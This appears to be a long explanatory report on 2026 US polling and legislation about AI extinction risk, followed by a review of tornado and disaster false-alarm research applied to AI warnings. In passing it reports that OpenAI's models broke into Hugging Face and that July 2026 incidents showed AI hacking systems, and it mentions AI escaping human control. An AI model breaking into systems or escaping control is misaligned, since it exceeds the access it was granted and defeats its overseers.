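After the episode, the parties differed most on how serious the danger was. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18 to 21 September, found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. In the October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 63% of Democrats thought AI was bad for society, while 51% of Republicans thought it was beneficial.

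Many of Trump's supporters did not share his view. In a Politico poll taken around the time he was calling the danger a hoax, 60% of his 2024 voters said there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. Some of his voters answered before his posts, and others may never have seen them. The ten-point gap between the two groups is small by the standards of American politics. Rutgers found an even smaller gap on policy, where 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans favoured strict regulation.

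### What followed in Congress

The first political reactions crossed party lines. According to Lichtenberg, within about two days the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, arranged a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers".

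Later in September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and set up a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objected that the list of traits would cover existing systems. Axios reported on 9 September that Sanders had already proposed a ban, so the idea did not come from Coxon's post, but the post probably brought the bill more attention.

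Public support for anything like this depends on the options pollsters offer. When Politico's pollsters offered two, 48% said AI was already good enough and developers should pause to reduce the risk, while 31% preferred to carry on for the sake of the benefits. Quinnipiac offered four, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause when the only alternative is carrying on would apparently choose a slowdown if they could. A milder bill would start with far more support, since 86% told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

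Casar moved some way in that direction. In November he named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, as a priority for the next Congress. This is the process that worried Hubinger. Banning it would leave most existing AI products untouched, but lawmakers would have to define it when AI already does much of the work of building AI. Sanders kept to the wider bill. In a Senate speech in early December, he again asked for both a pause and a ban, neither of which Congress had passed. Newsweek covered the speech in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

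## Whether false alarms erode trust: evidence from disaster warnings

None of the pollsters in September 2026 asked whether earlier warnings about AI had made people harder to convince. Weather researchers have studied the same problem for decades with tornadoes, hurricanes and floods. They have better data because American forecasters issue thousands of tornado warnings a year and can usually tell soon afterwards which were wrong. Their findings still conflict, and how far they apply to AI depends partly on why they conflict.

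### Counting false alarms

The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, set out the four possible outcomes:

- Hit: forecasters warn, and a tornado comes.
- False alarm: forecasters warn, and no tornado comes.
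- Miss: a tornado comes without a warning.
- All clear: there is no warning and no tornado.

The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that turn out to be false:

false alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms)

About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms. This ratio leaves out the times when forecasters correctly issued no warning, so it can be 75% even if they are right about nearly every hour of the year. More seriously, it leaves out the tornadoes they failed to warn about, so forecasters can cut false alarms by warning less often, and the ratio won't include the additional tornadoes they miss.

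An experiment on salting roads puts numbers on this trade-off. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had students play a company that protects a town's roads from ice. The students made decisions for 60 nights, 18 of which turned out to be freezing. Most of them received advice from a computer program, and the researchers varied how likely frost had to be before the program recommended salt:

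| Chance of frost needed | Recommendations to salt | Hits | False alarms | Misses | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 18 | 38 | 0 | 68% |
| 20% | 45 | 16 | 29 | 2 | 64% |
| 30% | 30 | 12 | 18 | 6 | 60% |
| 40% | 15 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 53% |

At the 20% setting, the ratio is 29 ÷ 45, or 64%. Raising the setting to 40% removes 21 of the 29 false alarms, but the program then misses 11 frosts instead of two.

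Real forecasters also have to trade false alarms against missed events. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) cites research showing that after 2012, when the Weather Service put more emphasis on avoiding false tornado alarms, the false alarm ratio fell, but so did the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned of in advance. Only better instruments or better science can reduce both false alarms and missed tornadoes. Sutter and Simmons (2010), in *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes*, estimate that the Doppler radars of the 1990s raised the share of tornadoes with a warning from 35% to 60%, while the false alarm ratio fell slightly, from 79% to 76%.

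### Shocks, salt and seasons

Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, did the classic experiments on false alarms and described them in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened people with painful electric shocks and then cancelled the threat. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, he found that every false alarm made the warning system seem less trustworthy.

In some of his experiments, the warning came in three stages, and people had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first stage began, so cancelling the threat later would not have saved them the effort. A cry-wolf effect is probably easiest to find in a laboratory, because there is one source of warnings, one danger, and no doubt about whether the shock came.

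LeClerc and Joslyn had students decide whether to salt roads against frost. Salting cost $1,000 a night in play money, and leaving the roads bare on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting made sense if the chance of frost was at least 20%. The key comparison was between students who received 29 false alarms in 45 recommendations and students who received 38 in 56. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that the students with more false alarms followed the advice less, trusted it less and made worse decisions. LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate, and they knew of no earlier controlled experiment that had found a significant cry-wolf effect on weather decisions.

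The program with the higher false-alarm ratio recommended salt on 56 nights out of 60, so its advice hardly distinguished one night from another. Its 11 extra recommendations would have cost $11,000 to follow and saved $10,000 in penalties. Students who stopped listening may have noticed, correctly, that the advice had become less useful, which could explain why such a small rise in the ratio, from 64% to 68%, made any difference. A forecaster would see the same drop in response if people had instead grown numb to good warnings.

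Cutting the false-alarm ratio slightly, from 64% to 60%, made no significant difference, and at the lowest ratio the students' decisions got worse again, probably because the program now missed most of the frosts. Students with the fewest false alarms rated the forecasts most trustworthy, yet their decisions matched the advice no more often than those of students who hadn't received it. Telling students the probability of frost along with the advice helped most. It improved both their compliance and their decisions, perhaps because someone who hears "25%" doesn't feel misled when the night stays mild.

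A larger experiment separated the effect of false alarms from that of missed alarms. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, recruited 2,000 people in Britain. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants had 500 points, which they would lose in extreme weather unless they had bought protection. They saw a forecast giving the percentage chance of extreme weather, plus a warning if it was 60% or more, and then stated the most they would pay for protection.

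For nine seasons, a third of the participants received accurate forecasts, a third received too many warnings and a third received too few. In the tenth season everyone received accurate forecasts, so any difference between the groups came from their past experience. The ratios in this table follow from the outcomes that the researchers report for the first nine seasons:

| Forecasts in seasons 1–9 | False alarm ratio | Average offer after a warning in season 10 | Average offer without a warning |
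|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | about 25% | 330 points | 170 points |
| Too many warnings | about 58% | 305 points | 170 points |
| Too few warnings | about 80% | 349 points | 202 points |

People who had received too many warnings offered 25 points less after a new one, a fall of about 8%. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues describe this cry-wolf effect as small, at 0.2 standard deviations. The probability stated in the forecast mattered more than past errors, and even people who had received many false alarms offered more when that probability was higher.

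The bottom row of the table is evidence against judging warnings by the false alarm ratio alone. The participants with the worst ratio were the most willing to pay, whether or not they received a warning. They had seen only one or two warnings each on average, and extreme weather had struck without warning in nearly half their seasons. They apparently concluded that the forecasts understated the danger. Harm that nobody predicted can make people more cautious, even if most of the few warnings they heard were false.

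### Deaths, interviews and surveys

The most worrying evidence from outside the laboratory comes from casualty records. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher and expected injuries 14 to 32% higher, other things being equal. The pattern held whichever areas and periods they used to calculate the ratio. They also estimated that the fall in the national ratio over those years reduced deaths by 4 to 11%.

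These are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe how people responded to warnings. The result for deaths also rests on few tornadoes. According to the same two economists' 2010 chapter, fewer than 350 of the almost 21,000 tornadoes in those years killed anyone, and 41 of them caused half the deaths. In the same chapter, warnings more than 15 minutes ahead were associated with more deaths than no warning at all. The long warnings are unlikely to have caused the extra deaths. Forecasters may see the worst storms coming earlier, in a way that the statistical controls didn't capture, and a similar hidden difference could explain part of the false alarm result. The finding on injuries is more reliable, because almost 2,000 tornadoes injured somebody.

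Trainor and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone about what they had done during 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of each event. Nearly two thirds of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most of the areas had a false alarm ratio above 50%. Once the researchers took other factors into account, a county's actual ratio did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were.

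The actual false alarm ratio did predict how people responded. Trainor and colleagues estimate that a ratio ten percentage points higher lowered the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing by about 39%. They knew of no earlier direct evidence of this kind, and they urge caution in interpreting it. Their response rate was only 11%. It is also puzzling that people would react to a ratio they seem unaware of, though they could have learned to wait without being able to say how often the sirens had been wrong.

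Lim and colleagues found that neither the share of false alarms among a county's tornado warnings nor the number of warnings predicted whether people reported acting on an alert. They ran four online surveys, with 4,162 participants, in 12 southeastern states in the summer of 2016. On average, participants estimated that 39% of the warnings in their area were false alarms. The actual average for their counties was about 87%, and roughly three in ten participants lived where every tornado warning of the past five years had been false.

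People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, but this doesn't show that false alarms encourage people to take shelter. People who thought the alerts were more accurate were also more likely to have acted, and the two beliefs were almost unrelated. One explanation is that people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and more correct alerts, and also act more. Another is that some people choose high numbers on any scale from 0 to 100.

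Lim and colleagues also asked how people react when a tornado doesn't come. About 58% agreed that a false alarm made them more likely to listen next time, while 44% agreed that it made them more critical. Participants reported feeling much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during the warning, and no more anger.

### Why the findings differ

Findings conflict partly because studies measure different things under the name "false alarm". The Weather Service doesn't announce that a warning was false, so people form their own impression of its record and may disagree about whether the same warning was a false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning that happened not to come true. Another 35% described a warning given without good cause, and a few of them accused forecasters of lying. About 7% described a siren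 test or a broken siren.

In the same interviews, people who trusted their local weather providers also thought false alarms were rarer. Accurate forecasts may have earned that trust, or people may overlook the mistakes of forecasters they like. If they do, surveys that relate perceived false alarms to trust are using a measure of false alarms that partly reflects trust.

A county's false alarm ratio is also a crude measure of what any resident has lived through, because counties are much larger than the track of a tornado. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* describes how county-wide warnings covered many people who were a safe distance from the storm. In October 2007 the Weather Service began to warn smaller areas instead, which should have cut the warned area by 70 to 75%. Under the older system especially, a warning could count as a hit for the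 county and still be a false alarm to most people who heard it. This makes a real effect harder to detect, so the lack of a link in Lim and colleagues' surveys is weaker evidence than their sample size suggests.

The studies also measure different outcomes. Much of the research that Trainor and colleagues review, on hurricanes and floods as well as tornadoes, finds no cry-wolf effect on what people think or do. Both this finding and the casualty figures could be right, because a small change in behaviour can cause a large change in deaths. Suppose that sheltering removes nine tenths of the risk of dying in a tornado. If the share of people who shelter falls from 60% to 52%, deaths rise by about 16%. A survey of 800 people could well miss a drop of eight points, while the rise in deaths would show up in the casualty records if there were enough tornadoes.

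False alarms probably reduce response, but usually by a modest amount, and people probably keep listening to a source that is wrong three times out of four. The experiments are the best evidence on whether the effect exists, because the researchers decided who received the false alarms, but they are a poor guide to its size in real life. Hembach-Stunden's participants could win at most £5 on top of their fee, while a family in a mobile home has much more to lose by ignoring a siren.

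### False alarms about rare catastrophes

Lim told Nautilus that the way people respond to tornado warnings in regions used to them may not reliably predict how people would respond to an unprecedented dam failure. One example is the dam upstream of Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State. In July 2020 a siren and a loudspeaker told residents that the dam had failed and that they should leave at once. Workers had set off the alarm by accident. It was the first of eight false alarms in four years.

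One resident, Collienne Becker, who had expected to die that morning, told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded, and said nobody joined him there. But the head of the local centre for older people said the false alarms had left her organisation better prepared. People in Hawaii were similarly divided after a false alert about an incoming missile in January 2018. At least one told researchers he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be more ready to take precautions next time.

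These are anecdotes, and they concern faulty equipment or human error, not forecasts that experts made in good faith. But Hawaii had one false alarm and Carnation had eight, which fits a distinction Mackie draws in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London. Mackie writes that a single false alarm usually doesn't reduce later response if people understand why it happened, but that the same isn't true of repeated false alarms.

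### From tornadoes to AI

A tornado warning covers a specific area and period, comes from a public agency that most people know, and concerns one storm among many. Forecasters can later check it against what happened. Warnings that AI could cause human extinction have none of these features. Some of these differences could make false alarms erode trust more, and others less.

Most extinction warnings carry no date, so they can't strictly become false alarms, and no false alarm ratio can be calculated for them. Mackie compares a well-made warning to fire insurance, which isn't a mistake just because the house never burns down. But listeners may still count undated warnings as false alarms. Many of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed defined the term in their own way, and the man who remembered writing about AI and the end of humanity in 1984 had evidently decided that enough time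 had passed to call the warning false. An undated warning may therefore lose trust more slowly than a failed tornado warning, but it also doesn't tell people when to act.

Sutter and Simmons count about 3,500 tornado warnings a year between 1996 and 2004, each in force for 41 minutes on average, so people in tornado country see the results of many separate warnings. People who warn about AI, by contrast, mostly repeat one forecast about one future event, so hearing it ten times doesn't mean seeing ten failures. This should slow the loss of trust, unless listeners count each repetition as another failure.

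About one tornado warning in four comes true, which reminds people why they should listen. Warnings that AI could cause human extinction are at a large disadvantage, because nobody would survive to see one come true. Anyone who checks the record will find that humanity survived after every extinction warning so far, and they would find this even if the danger had been great. The record is therefore poor evidence about the danger, but it could still wear down trust, because it can never include a correct warning that would restore credibility.

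Smaller events may partly take the place of warnings that come true. In Engagious' tests, participants took future dangers more seriously after hearing how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Hembach-Stunden's result suggests that harm nobody warned about could have a similar effect, by convincing people that the experts had been too relaxed. That would help explain why the audience for warnings about AI grew in 2026 even though none of the extinction warnings had come true.

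False alarms about AI probably erode trust faster than false alarms about tornadoes, because some of the best-known AI warnings come from the heads of companies that build it, while the National Weather Service plays no part in causing tornadoes. If people forgive mistakes by forecasters they trust, they will probably be less forgiving of AI company heads, whom most Americans distrust. Listeners may also blame one speaker for another's failed prediction, as President Trump did when he linked people who warn about AI to old claims about the climate.

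Failed warnings on one subject might even lead people to ignore warnings on others. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings, told Nautilus that people who receive too many phone alerts about missing persons may switch off all alerts and then miss one about a tornado. Similarly, failed forecasts about AI and jobs could make people stop listening to warnings about extinction, though nobody has tested this. But because the warnings come from many sources, a new speaker can start with a fairly clean record. Coxon, for example, was little known before September 2026 and had no history of failed predictions.

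Nobody keeps an agreed record of how often warnings about AI prove right. Even a good record may matter little. In the tornado surveys, people in the Southeast misjudged the false alarm ratio by almost 50 percentage points, although the government can calculate it. Without any record, people's beliefs about past AI warnings can be even less accurate, and they probably reflect what people already think of the speakers. Someone who trusts AI researchers may never notice a failed prediction, while someone who distrusts them may remember failures that never happened.

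The remedy that worked in the experiments, stating a probability, may work less well for AI. The students in LeClerc and Joslyn's experiments could compare the stated chance of frost with the temperature night after night. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% concerns an event that can happen only once, so listeners have no way to learn whether his 10% is as reliable as a forecaster's. Survival to 2036 would not prove him wrong, but the experiments don't show that the public would accept this.

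The action being urged also differs. A household can take shelter from a tornado in minutes, but only governments and companies can slow AI development, and they would give up much more by doing so. None of these researchers studied lawmakers. A legislator who has heard many failed warnings might react as a householder does, or might care mainly about whether voters still believe the warnings.

The tornado research applies best to the few AI warnings that give a date, such as Coxon's. If humanity is still here in 2031, many people will treat his post as a false alarm, whatever its exact wording. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found that false alarms in the earliest seasons reduced people's response to the last warning about as much as recent ones did. But their experiment ran through all ten seasons in about ten minutes, so it is weak evidence of what people will remember after several years.

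## How many false alarms a warning is worth

False alarms probably reduce trust in a forecaster somewhat, but a forecaster who never raises one must be keeping quiet about many real dangers. How many false alarms people should accept depends on the burden of responding and how much harm the response prevents. Weather researchers have had a simple rule for this since the 1920s.

### The cost-loss rule

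Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a harm that would cost L. People who take the precaution pay C whatever happens. People who don't take it pay L if the harm comes and nothing if it doesn't, which averages out at p × L, where p is the probability of harm. So the precaution is worth taking, on average, if

p > C ÷ L

In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give an example for users of weather forecasts. If a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking whenever the chance of bad weather is above 10%.

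Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied the rule to the fable. Six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, so answering an alarm costs $60, and three sheep at $200 each are worth $600. The ratio is again a tenth, so the boy should shout if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance of a wolf, and as many as 90% of his alarms could be false. The villagers in the story stop coming when only about two thirds have been false. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were. This defends only a boy who believed there might be a wolf, and the boy in the original fable was lying.

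Katja Grace of AI Impacts made the same argument in 2026 with AI in mind. If a wolf attack is a hundred times as bad as turning out to stop one, she wrote, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. The break-even point is 99 because responding to 99 false alarms and one real one is exactly as bad as one attack. Several people had asked Grace whether AI safety researchers had cried wolf about some earlier GPT model. She knew of nobody who had, but she thought that hurrying to deny it wrongly implied that even one mistaken warning would be shameful. People who believe they will get only one chance to raise the alarm will save it for a danger that nobody could deny, and by then it may be too late to do much.

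The figure of 99 is an average. If one alarm in a hundred is real, there is still a 37% chance that the first 99 will all be false, so a village that had turned out 99 times for nothing would have only a little reason to doubt the boy.

The figure also assumes that the boy spots every wolf. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, derives a more general limit, under which the number of warnings per event must stay below the share of events that forecasters catch divided by the cost-loss ratio. With Grace's ratio of 1 to 100, the limit is 100 alarms per attack if the boy catches every attack, and 50 if he misses half. Stephenson adds that forecasters usually catch a smaller share of events as the events become rarer and more extreme. For the very rarest events, a system that aims to keep average losses low should warn much less often than the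 events occur. Grace's number is therefore hard to apply directly to AI, since nobody knows what share of AI catastrophes the people now warning would see coming.

But people who face ruin care about more than their average loss. In one of Stephenson's examples, a hazard strikes on one day in 30 and protection costs a tenth of the damage. Average losses are lowest if forecasters accept false alarms on 8% of the harmless days, or about two a month. To limit losses in an unusually bad month, they should accept them on 23% of those days, or nearly seven a month. This argument for tolerating false alarms applies fully to extinction, because nobody could make up the loss later.

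### Listeners with less at stake

One reader of Grace's essay objected that the shepherd and his neighbours may have different amounts at stake. A wolf attack may be 100 times as bad for the shepherd as answering an alarm, but only 10 times as bad for his neighbours. If there are 20 false alarms for every real attack, answering all 21 alarms to prevent one attack is worthwhile for the shepherd but not for his neighbours. They would be right to stay at home, so they would not be there to help when the wolf came.

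The shepherd could still get his neighbours to come by paying them. He gains 79 from each attack they prevent and they lose 11, so he could cover their loss and keep most of his gain.

Similarly, everyone would lose if AI caused human extinction, but slowing AI development would mainly hurt the companies, their investors and people waiting for the benefits. A company's managers could agree with Hubinger about the danger and still conclude that slowing down alone isn't in the company's interest.

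Roulston and Smith modelled listeners who respond less as the share of false alarms rises, whatever their own costs and losses. Forecasters who know this can do better by warning only when they are more confident. In the simplest version of the model, where every forecast probability is equally common and precautions cost very little, the best threshold for warning is about 58%, far higher than the cost-loss rule alone would give. Britain's Met Office used a similar threshold at the time, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather.

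Another reader drew the same lesson for AI, that people have a reason to save their credibility if the public overreacts to false alarms, and thought Grace's point was that the public should stop overreacting. Even if the public doesn't change, saving credibility may not achieve much. In Roulston and Smith's model, a higher threshold for warning can cut expected costs by more than half if confident forecasts are common and listeners are only mildly intolerant of false alarms. If confident forecasts are rare and listeners are very intolerant, the saving is under 5%, because forecasters who wait until they are nearly certain hardly ever warn. Warnings of extinction from AI look more like the second case.

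Roulston and Smith recommend that forecasters state a probability and leave the decision to the listener. A shepherd who hears "5%" would respond, a neighbour with a ratio of 10 to 1 would not, and neither could complain of being misled. This works for households that can act separately, but a government deciding whether to restrict AI has to choose one threshold for everybody.

### What a quiet decade should do to belief

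Suppose a listener gives each of two views a 50% chance of being right. On the first view, a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening in any decade, and on the second it has a 0.1% chance. A decade then passes without a catastrophe.

The first view gave a quiet decade a 90% chance and the second gave it 99.9%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs, weights each view by how strongly it predicted what happened:

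belief in the 10% view = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999) = about 47%

The table continues the calculation and compares it with the case of a warner who put the risk at 90% per decade. The "risk" columns give the probability that the listener should assign to a catastrophe in the next decade, taking both views into account.

| Quiet decades | Belief in a 10% warner | Risk | Belief in a 90% warner | Risk |
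|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.1% | 50% | 45% |
| 1 | 47% | 4.8% | 9% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 45% | 4.5% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 37% | 3.8% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

An honest low-probability warning therefore loses little credibility when nothing happens, far less than a confident one does. About 22 quiet decades would damage a 10% warning as badly as one quiet decade damages a 90% warning. After five quiet decades, a listener who heard the 10% warning should still put the risk in the next decade at nearly 4%, well above the 1% at which Grace's villagers should turn out.

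The listener's initial estimate matters more than the quiet decades do. If she had given the 10% view only a 1% chance of being right, she would have started with a risk of about 0.2%, and a quiet decade would hardly have changed it. People who disagree about AI mostly disagree about the initial estimate, and pointing to past warnings won't settle that.

The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same in every decade. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* that many risks grow. He imagines a doctor who warns a patient that an experimental drug may be unsafe at 100 mg, then at 250, then at 500. The patient survives each dose, decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander thinks people make the same mistake when they dismiss warnings about the next AI model because the last one was harmless. He contrasts this with a pundit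 who predicts at every election that the winners will abolish democracy. That risk doesn't have to rise from one election to the next, so the pundit should lose credibility with each wrong prediction, quickly if she claimed to be nearly certain and slowly if she gave it a 2% chance.

The comparison with the drug is partly fair, because AI does become more powerful, and safe experience with a weak model is little evidence that a much stronger one is safe. But every drug is lethal at some dose, and critics deny that AI must become lethal to humanity at some level of ability. Alexander claims only that it would be surprising if AI never became able to do things like hack important systems, which the incidents of July 2026 suggest it already can.

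A conditional warning is even harder to test. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that humanity will go extinct if somebody builds superintelligence, so a decade in which nobody builds it is no evidence against their claim.

### A 5% chance of wolf

*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (Woods, 2022) retells the fable with an honest boy. He shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf, the villagers find none, and they call him an alarmist. The next day some of them stay in bed and feel smug when no wolf appears. On the third day nobody comes, and a wolf eats everyone.

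If each of the boy's warnings has a 5% chance of being right, there is a 90% chance that the first two will both be false alarms. He would have to shout 14 times before a wolf was more likely than not to have appeared. So the villagers should not have treated two false alarms as proof that he was wrong.

Woods compares this with the years before Covid-19, when people grew used to disease scares that came to nothing. One of her examples is mistaken, because H1N1 did become a pandemic in 2009, though a much milder one than many had feared. Her mistake is an example of how people often misremember which alarms were false.

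Readers raised several objections to the parable. One asked how the boy knew that the chance was 5% and not 0.001%. The villagers had no record of his earlier forecasts, and a stranger who announces a small chance of disaster may have made the number up. Another distinguished a boy who says there is a 5% chance of a wolf on any evening from one who raises the alarm whenever he thinks the chance has reached 5%. People learn to ignore the second boy, as they ignore oversensitive car alarms. A third objected that many real alarmists say a disaster will definitely happen, so they deserve to lose credibility when it doesn't, and they can't defend themselves by saying they gave it only a 5% chance.

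Another suggestion was that the boy should have argued separately that there was a 5% chance of a wolf and that 5% was enough to act on. People who warn about AI often combine the two claims. A listener may then reject a sensible estimate because she dislikes the policy that came with it, or accept a drastic policy because the estimate alarmed her.

### Keeping score

Someone who gives each warning a 5% chance of coming true can be wrong about almost everything and never have to admit it. Grace recognizes this problem and doesn't want to give alarmists an excuse to raise any number of alarms. She proposes collecting detailed track records of the predictions that people and movements make, and scoring them.

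Forecasters already have methods for scoring probabilities, such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes the chance is 10% can expect a score of 0.09 if she says 10%, 0.10 if she says 0% and 0.25 if she says 50%, so she does best by being honest. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

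However, the expected difference in score between saying 10% and saying 0% is only 0.01, so it takes many forecasts to distinguish someone who carefully warns of unlikely dangers from someone who dismisses every danger. On any one occasion, the person who dismisses the danger will usually score better.

It also matters which forecasts people score. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated a forecaster who used all the available information and an "extremist" who added a large fixed amount to every forecast. Over all cases, the extremist's average squared error was about ten times as large (6.96 against 0.67). Over only the most extreme 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was smaller (1.61 against 2.12). If people check forecasts only after a disaster, forecasters can look more accurate by always predicting one. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation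 Dilemma* (2023) explains that such forecasters aren't penalized for false alarms, because nobody examines the forecast when the disaster doesn't come.

Critics who collect failed warnings about AI make the opposite selection, looking only at cases where nothing happened. This makes everyone who gives a warning look foolish and rewards people who never give one. A fair score has to include failed warnings, warnings that came true, and harms that sceptics said would not happen.

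The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks short-term forecasts against what happened. In 2022 the institute asked 169 people, some of them experts on particular dangers and others "superforecasters" with proven records, to forecast risks to humanity. By mid-2025 it could score 38 of the short-term questions, and the two groups had done about equally well. This result gives no reason to prefer either group's view of extinction.

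Grace's remedy is a good one for people who make many dated predictions. It can't be used to score a forecast of extinction directly, and skill at predicting next year's events may not carry over to an unprecedented one. As a partial solution, one of Woods's readers suggested asking what else the warner's theory implies. If a boy is right to expect wolves tonight, there may be dead sheep by noon. Someone who expects AI to escape human control could say which smaller failures should come first, and by when. A warner who refuses to name any should start with little credibility, whether or not she attaches a percentage to her warning.

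### Disasters that leave no survivors

Extinction would leave nobody to look back on it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate risks from past frequencies will therefore systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes that destroy observers. Ćirković had argued in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) that we can expect a large catastrophe tomorrow, but can't expect to find traces of one yesterday that would have prevented our existence. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* extends this to prophets of doom, arguing that they may be better at their job than they look, since we notice their failures only because we are alive.

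If this is right, the worked example above is wrong, because a quiet decade should not have changed the listener's mind. The listener's credence in both warners would stay at 50%, instead of falling to 47% for the 10% warner and 9% for the 90% warner. The anthropic shadow would therefore mainly protect the credibility of people who confidently predict doom.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that survivorship does not bias estimates of risk based on the historical record. In an example adapted from Ćirković and colleagues, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and life survives only one eruption in ten. Survivors who look back will find eruptions in about one period in 11, so eruptions will seem 5.5 times rarer than they were. Thomas accepts this figure. But if eruptions really were that common, life would have only about a 0.25% chance of lasting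 ten periods, compared with 43% if they happened in one period in 11. The existence of survivors is therefore strong evidence for the lower rate, and over a long record the two effects cancel out.

Defenders of the shadow reply that a dead person can't observe anything, so the living learn nothing new from being alive. Thomas answers that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had different evidence. He imagines a Martian who studies the earth and would have survived its destruction. The Martian and the human know the same facts about eruptions, so it would be odd if they had to draw different conclusions. *Against Anthropic Shadow* adds that the argument works only if people count themselves among a very specific group of observers.

 

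Thomas has the stronger argument, at least for dangers that were present all along. Survival is then evidence, but only about the risks people actually ran. Nobody has yet lived through a decade with superintelligence, so the quiet decades so far provide little evidence about how dangerous one would be.

### When almost any precaution seems worth it

The cost-loss rule becomes problematic when the loss is vast, because it can justify precautions against very unlikely harms. If extinction means 8 billion deaths, a precaution that takes one life is worth taking at a probability of one in 8 billion. Counting future generations lowers that threshold further. Roulston and Smith note that when the ratio of cost to loss falls to zero, people following the rule should take the precaution every time. Philosophers discuss an extreme version called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your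 wallet and threatens a harm so enormous that even a minute chance of it seems to justify handing it over.

The rule needs at least three limits here.

A probability belongs in the formula only if reasons support it. People can at least argue about the reasons for a 10% chance of extinction. But nobody can tell one in a billion from one in a trillion by judgement, and if the loss is large enough, the decision depends entirely on which is right. Below some threshold, a stated probability means only that the speaker can't rule something out, so it should be left out of the formula. Nobody has a principled way to set that threshold, but Hubinger's figure is far above any plausible one, so critics who reject it have to dispute his reasons and can't simply call it a Pascal's mugging.

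The value of a precaution also depends on how much it lowers the risk, rather than on how large the risk is. If a six-month pause cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.9%, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, it would be justified only if the loss from extinction were at least 1,000 times the cost of the pause. If the pause let less careful developers take the lead and raised the chance to 10.1%, no loss, however large, could justify it. A precaution may also carry a small risk of catastrophe, and the size of that possible loss counts against it. A ban on some kind of AI, for instance, might delay a defence against a pandemic.

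Finally, the rule treats each alarm separately and assumes that the hundredth response is no more of a burden than the first. One of Woods's readers imagined a village that responded to so many 5% warnings that its exhausted people could harvest only half the crop, and a fifth of them starved. A society that took every precaution against every conceivable catastrophe would run out of money and patience, and the people who watch for one danger are not the best judges of what else society needs.

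For AI, these harms remain mostly hypothetical. Companies did not pause after the March 2023 letter, so that warning took up attention and perhaps reduced trust, but people did not lose the benefits of the technology. A long halt would deprive people of whatever medicines, income and knowledge AI might have provided in the meantime.

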